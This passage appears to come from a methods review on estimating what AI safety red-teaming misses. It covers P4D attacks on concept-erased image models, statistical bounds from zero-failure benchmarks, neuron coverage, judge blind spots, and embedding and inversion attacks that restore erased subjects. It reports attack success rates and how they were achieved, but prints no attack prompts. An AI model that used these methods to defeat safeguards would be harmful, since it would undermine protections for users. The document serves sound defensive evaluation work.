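Chin and colleagues didn't make such an estimate, but their published rates are enough for a rough one. P4D-N, which starts from random tokens, defeated ESD on 50.65% of the prompts. P4D-K, which adds tokens to the original prompt, defeated it on 47.19%. Since the two together covered 66.58%, both succeeded on 50.65 + 47.19 − 66.58 = 31.26%. The formula then gives

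$$\frac{50.65 \times 47.19}{31.26} \approx 76.5\%$$

If the two variants find failures independently, about 76.5% of the starting prompts can be turned into failures, and the searches missed about 36 of them. Because the list of starting prompts is short, chance alone could move the estimate between about 71% and 81%.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the 76.5% estimate is too low. They ran P4D-N with prompts of 8, 16 and 32 tokens, which defeated ESD on 54.85%, 50.65% and 59.00% of the starting prompts, respectively. At least one of the three lengths succeeded on 77.91% of the starting prompts. This is only slightly above the estimate, but it is a minimum that further searches would probably raise.

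The likely reason is that the searches aren't independent. P4D-N and P4D-K use the same target picture, reduce the same error and choose tokens in the same way, so a prompt that is easy for one is probably easy for the other. This increases the overlap $m$, which lowers the estimate. Suppose all 100 prompts in a set can be turned into failures, but each search succeeds on 80% of an easy half and 20% of a hard half. Each search then finds 50 failures. They share 32 from the easy half and 2 from the hard half, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, rather than the true 100.

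Positive correlation causes the same error in other fields. Doctors who record an infection in a hospital database often also report it to a disease register. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that comparing two such sources makes the disease look rarer than it is, and recommends using at least three. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates could be far too low. They recommend using at least four inspectors and a version of the method that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

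Overlap can also be misleadingly small. Against the negative prompt, P4D-N succeeded on 25.44% of prompts, P4D-K on 20.36%, and both on only 4.82%, or about ten prompts. The formula then estimates that an impossible 107% of the prompts can be turned into failures. With so few shared successes, a difference of two or three prompts changes the result greatly. The method also assumes a fixed set of breakable prompts, but whether a prompt counts as breakable depends partly on how long the search runs and how many images the tester generates.

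It may be more useful to count kinds of failure than starting prompts, since hundreds of successful prompts might exploit the same few weaknesses. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species. If $S(n)$ is the number of kinds found in $n$ tests, with $Q_1$ kinds appearing in exactly one test and $Q_2$ in exactly two, the estimated total is

$$\hat{S} \approx S(n) + \frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

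If a tester has found 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimate is 40 + 144/12 = 52. This is a lower bound on the expected total, and the tester must first decide which failures are of the same kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar estimate for changes to language-model prompts, and cautions that the result covers only what the chosen sampling process could still find. A safety tester therefore cannot use P4D data, however much there is, to estimate the failures that P4D cannot reach.

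### What a result with no failures rules out

When a test finds no failures, there is nothing to compare between searches, but the number of outputs tested still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each output independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on $p$ of about $3/n$.

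Before its final stage of training, the small OLMo model in Goodfire's early-warning experiment refused one mildly harmful request every time in 50,000 sampled answers. The upper limit on its failure rate is therefore 3/50,000 (0.006%), or about one failure in 16,700 answers. That limit applies only to the same checkpoint, request and sampling settings. It doesn't carry over to the finished model, which complied with the request far more often.

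In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how large a benchmark must be for a result with no failures to be informative. The middle column uses 520 prompts because that is the size of AdvBench, a commonly used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
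| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms, but that evidence about very rare and catastrophic ones will have to come from other sources.

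These figures assume independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, the usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from roughly 0.6% to 2%. The problem is worse when an attacker adapts each attempt to the last. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, so 100 failed attempts by one person don't reduce the upper limit to 3%.

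A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Write $q_1$ for its chance of success against an unsafe model and $q_0$ for its chance against an acceptable one. When the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. If $q_0$ is instead 0.85, the odds fall by only a third, because the attack succeeds against nearly everything and its failure was mostly due to chance.

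To estimate $q_1$, a tester needs a reference model known to have the ability in question. Kaur notes that laboratories often build one but almost never report the attack's success rate on it. An unrestricted version can be the reference, but it probably makes the estimate too high, because the danger is usually a safeguard with a serious gap, which is harder to defeat than no safeguard at all. A partly weakened model, such as one of the blends of defended and undefended weights used in the checkpoint audit, would be more realistic.

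None of these calculations applies to a different set of inputs. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they might still resemble real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

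### Why neuron coverage is a poor substitute

DeepXplore's neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the test inputs activate, is another possible sign of what a test has missed. It depends heavily on the network and data. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits through three networks and got coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%, while the full test set for a malware detector reached 100%. Higher coverage is useful to a safety tester only if it means that the tests found more faults.

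*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested this most directly. The researchers grouped misclassified images into clusters of similar mistakes and treated each cluster as one fault. Retraining a network on most of a cluster corrected about two thirds of the cluster's remaining images, but under a third of the images in other clusters, so the clusters seem to correspond at least roughly to separate causes. The researchers then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes and compared each set's neuron coverage with the number of faults it exposed.

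On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.22 and was never statistically significant. On handwritten digits, it was significant at two of five sizes, at 0.27 and 0.29. A measure of how much the images differed from each other correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.25 to 0.37. These correlations are still weak, but they suggest that varying the inputs is a better goal than activating neurons.

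Other studies point the same way:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that higher neuron coverage went with slightly lower scores on one measure of robustness, with correlations of −0.16 to −0.29.
- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried a more elaborate criterion on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with higher coverage contained fewer adversarial images, which are images altered to fool the network. The correlation was −0.54.
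- Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches guided by gradients. But retraining on the gradient method's examples didn't repair the defects that the coverage method had found, so the two methods may find different kinds.

One exception is *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which found that tests covering more "critical pathways" through a network failed more often. However, the researchers identified the important neurons partly by linking their activity to test failures. This makes the correlation less surprising, and a tester would need to have found some failures before using the measure.

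Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A large set of ordinary inputs can have high coverage without exposing any faults, even though a single input with very low coverage may expose a serious one. They also found that the score of a newer criterion, which measures how widely neuron outputs vary, changed by up to 10.42% when they ran the same images in a different order. That score has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

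These experiments used image classifiers, and there is less evidence for language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreak prompts and normal queries produce clearly different neuron coverage. That could help detect attacks, but it doesn't show that a test set with higher coverage finds more of them. *RACC* (2026) argues that the older criteria don't scale to language models and don't measure anything specific to safety. It instead measures how many safety-related concepts the prompts activate in the model's internal representations. In controlled tests, this measure was better at distinguishing effective jailbreaks from invalid or repetitive ones. The score would probably still miss a harm that those concepts don't represent.

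### Failures that the unrestricted version does not share

Many comparisons keep only inputs on which the unrestricted version produces prohibited content, so they discard every failure that occurs only in the safeguarded version. Chin and colleagues found prompts that defeated each safeguard, then tried the same prompts on the original Stable Diffusion. Their results suggest that there can be many such failures.

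| Search ran on | P4D-N prompts that also worked on the original | P4D-K prompts that also worked on the original |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 81.12% | 84.92% |
| SLD-MAX | 55.56% | 50.00% |
| SLD-STRONG | 47.37% | 50.00% |
| Negative prompt | 90.48% | 84.51% |

The 47.37% for SLD-STRONG is consistent with 27 of 57 prompts. The other 30 produced nudity from the safeguarded model but not from the original. A tester who counted only prompts that made both versions fail would have missed more than half of the failures found for SLD-STRONG.

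Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the prompts worked with almost any random seed and people rejected only about 2% of the flagged images as false alarms. The result is also strange because P4D had searched for these prompts on the original model, with the safeguard switched off. Perhaps subtracting the unwanted concepts from an incoherent prompt sometimes pushes the picture towards nudity instead of away from it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

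The remedy is to run the safeguarded version on the discarded inputs too. For the nudity benchmark from the first section, this means testing all 4,703 prompts instead of the 796 on which the original produced nudity, which requires about six times as many images. Testers should then check by hand any failures that seem to occur only in the safeguarded version. To search for more, they can use UnlearnDiffAtk with a target picture from another source. This method takes about as long per prompt as P4D.

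### Harms that the judge does not recognise

If both versions produce harmful output and the judge misses it, the result looks the same as two harmless answers. Better matching between the versions can't fix this. Chin and colleagues had people check every image the automatic detectors flagged. This removes false alarms but can't reveal harmful images the detectors missed.

A detector's accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't show how it will handle the strange ones that attacks produce. The classifier for French horns was nearly 100% accurate on a standard set of photographs. But among the images made from random tokens that it flagged, people found no French horn in 96%. For P4D-N's flagged images, the figure was 11%. The classifier's rate of missed horns was 0% on the photographs, but these false alarms give reason to doubt that the rate would stay that low on images from attacks.

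People therefore need to label a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed. If they find no harm in a sample of 300, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of passed outputs that are harmful is about 1%. Labeling 300 images at one minute each would take five hours, but an expert could need much longer to check each long technical answer.

The sample helps only if the reviewers know what to look for. A reviewer with a checklist for nudity may not notice a real person's face or a copied artwork. Asking some reviewers to describe anything objectionable, without a checklist, might reveal harms that nobody had planned to test for. This takes more time per output, and the reviewers will disagree more. Model diffing can suggest other subjects to examine, but it misses harmful behaviour that the safety training left unchanged.

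### Abilities that the unrestricted version has lost

A damaged reference model causes a similar problem. The ablated Llama agent described earlier failed at some tasks that the safeguarded version could do, so a tester who took its failures as proof that a task was impossible would have excluded those tasks.

Control tasks can expose this kind of damage before the safety test begins. In David and Gervais's study, they increased the number of runs by about half. A second reference model made by a different method is another useful check. If an ablated model can't answer a prohibited question but a fine-tuned one can, the tester should make sure that the fine-tuning didn't teach the answer, then keep the question. Downloading another altered model is easy, but making one requires computing time and someone to check that it still works.

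If every available reference model lacks an ability because the developer filtered the training data, neither step will reveal that ability. Revealing it would require a second model trained on unfiltered data, which few testers can afford.

### Filters outside the model

P4D tests the image model and the safeguards that act during image generation. A commercial product may also screen the user's request, inspect the finished image or send some requests to a different model. Testing without these layers can overstate how many failures users would see, because the product's filters might block them. It can also miss failures in the filters themselves, such as when a request gets through only because of an unusual spelling.

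The closest evidence in the study is that prompts that had defeated all four open safeguards had a low success rate on DALL·E 3. This shows that the complete product was harder to defeat with those prompts, but not whether the image model, its training or an outer filter was responsible.

Sending each prompt already found through the finished product takes only a few requests. A developer can also record which layer stopped each prompt, which an outsider usually can't. A new search through the whole product takes much longer because it can't follow gradients through most outer filters. Even without those filters, the black-box method Advprompt took hours per prompt, compared with half an hour or less for P4D. Repeated prohibited requests may also get the tester's account blocked unless the company has agreed to the test.

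### Inputs other than text

Besides writing a text prompt, users can control an image model by teaching it a new "word" from a few example pictures or by giving it a picture to edit. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of input on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three erasure methods: ESD; UCE, which edits the weights that connect the prompt to the picture; and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. The methods were used to erase ten everyday subjects, such as airplanes and cats, and an automatic detector counted how often the erased subject reappeared.

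| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text (Ring-A-Bell) | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted picture, using the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted picture, using the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

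The original model drew the requested subject 96.1% of the time with ordinary text prompts. After Receler was applied to erase the subject, an embedding learned on the erased model brought it back in more than half of the images. A tester who used only text would miss this and conclude that Receler had removed most of the model's ability to draw the subject and that adversarial prompts made no difference.

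The second and fourth attacks on non-text input use the unrestricted version as a stand-in for a target whose weights the attacker can't see. For embeddings, this worked much worse than using the erased model directly. Adding a little random noise to the example pictures raised the success rate from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for UCE, but hardly changed it for Receler. A tester with only the unrestricted version could therefore get very different results depending on a small detail of the method.

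The results for inverted pictures need more caution. *Inversion* runs the denoising process backwards, turning a finished picture into noise from which the model can redraw it. For the last two rows, Weng and colleagues inverted pictures and then ran the model forwards without a text prompt. The starting noise already contains information about an airplane, so a redrawn airplane doesn't prove that the model could generate one without that information. A useful control would be a model trained without pictures of airplanes. If it redrew the picture equally well, the information must have come from the noise. The reappearance still matters to a company that offers image editing, wherever the information came from.

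The amount of computation depends on the type of input. Learning an embedding took 1,500 optimisation steps per picture. With 150 pictures for each of ten subjects, that is 2.25 million steps for each model on which the tester learns embeddings. Inversion is a sensible first test because it needs no training, only one backward and one forward pass per picture.

### Failures that develop over many steps

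Most of the comparisons in the earlier sections judge one answer to one input. In a long conversation, or when an agent uses tools, small failures can add up. A test with no failures on 520 prompts leaves an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate per prompt. If every step of a 50-step task failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure would be about 25%. Real steps aren't independent, and an agent may become more or less cautious as the task goes on, so a test of single answers can't show how likely a failure is over a whole task.

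Comparing the two versions is also harder when a task takes many steps. Once they choose different actions, they see different files or web pages, so their inputs no longer match. One solution is to record a task up to a certain point, give both versions that history and compare only their next actions. This takes fairly little compute, since each version produces only one more answer at each chosen point. But if the recordings come from the unrestricted version, they may not include situations that only the safeguarded version would get into, such as a long series of partial refusals and retries.

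The other solution is to have both versions complete whole tasks with the same tools and compare the outcomes. This can expose failures that build up gradually, but each run may take dozens of model calls, and the tester has to reset the test environment every time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks end in a failure, the safeguarded version must complete 299 independent tasks without a failure. Repeating 30 tasks ten times would give about the same number of runs but much weaker evidence, because runs of the same task tend to fail in the same way.
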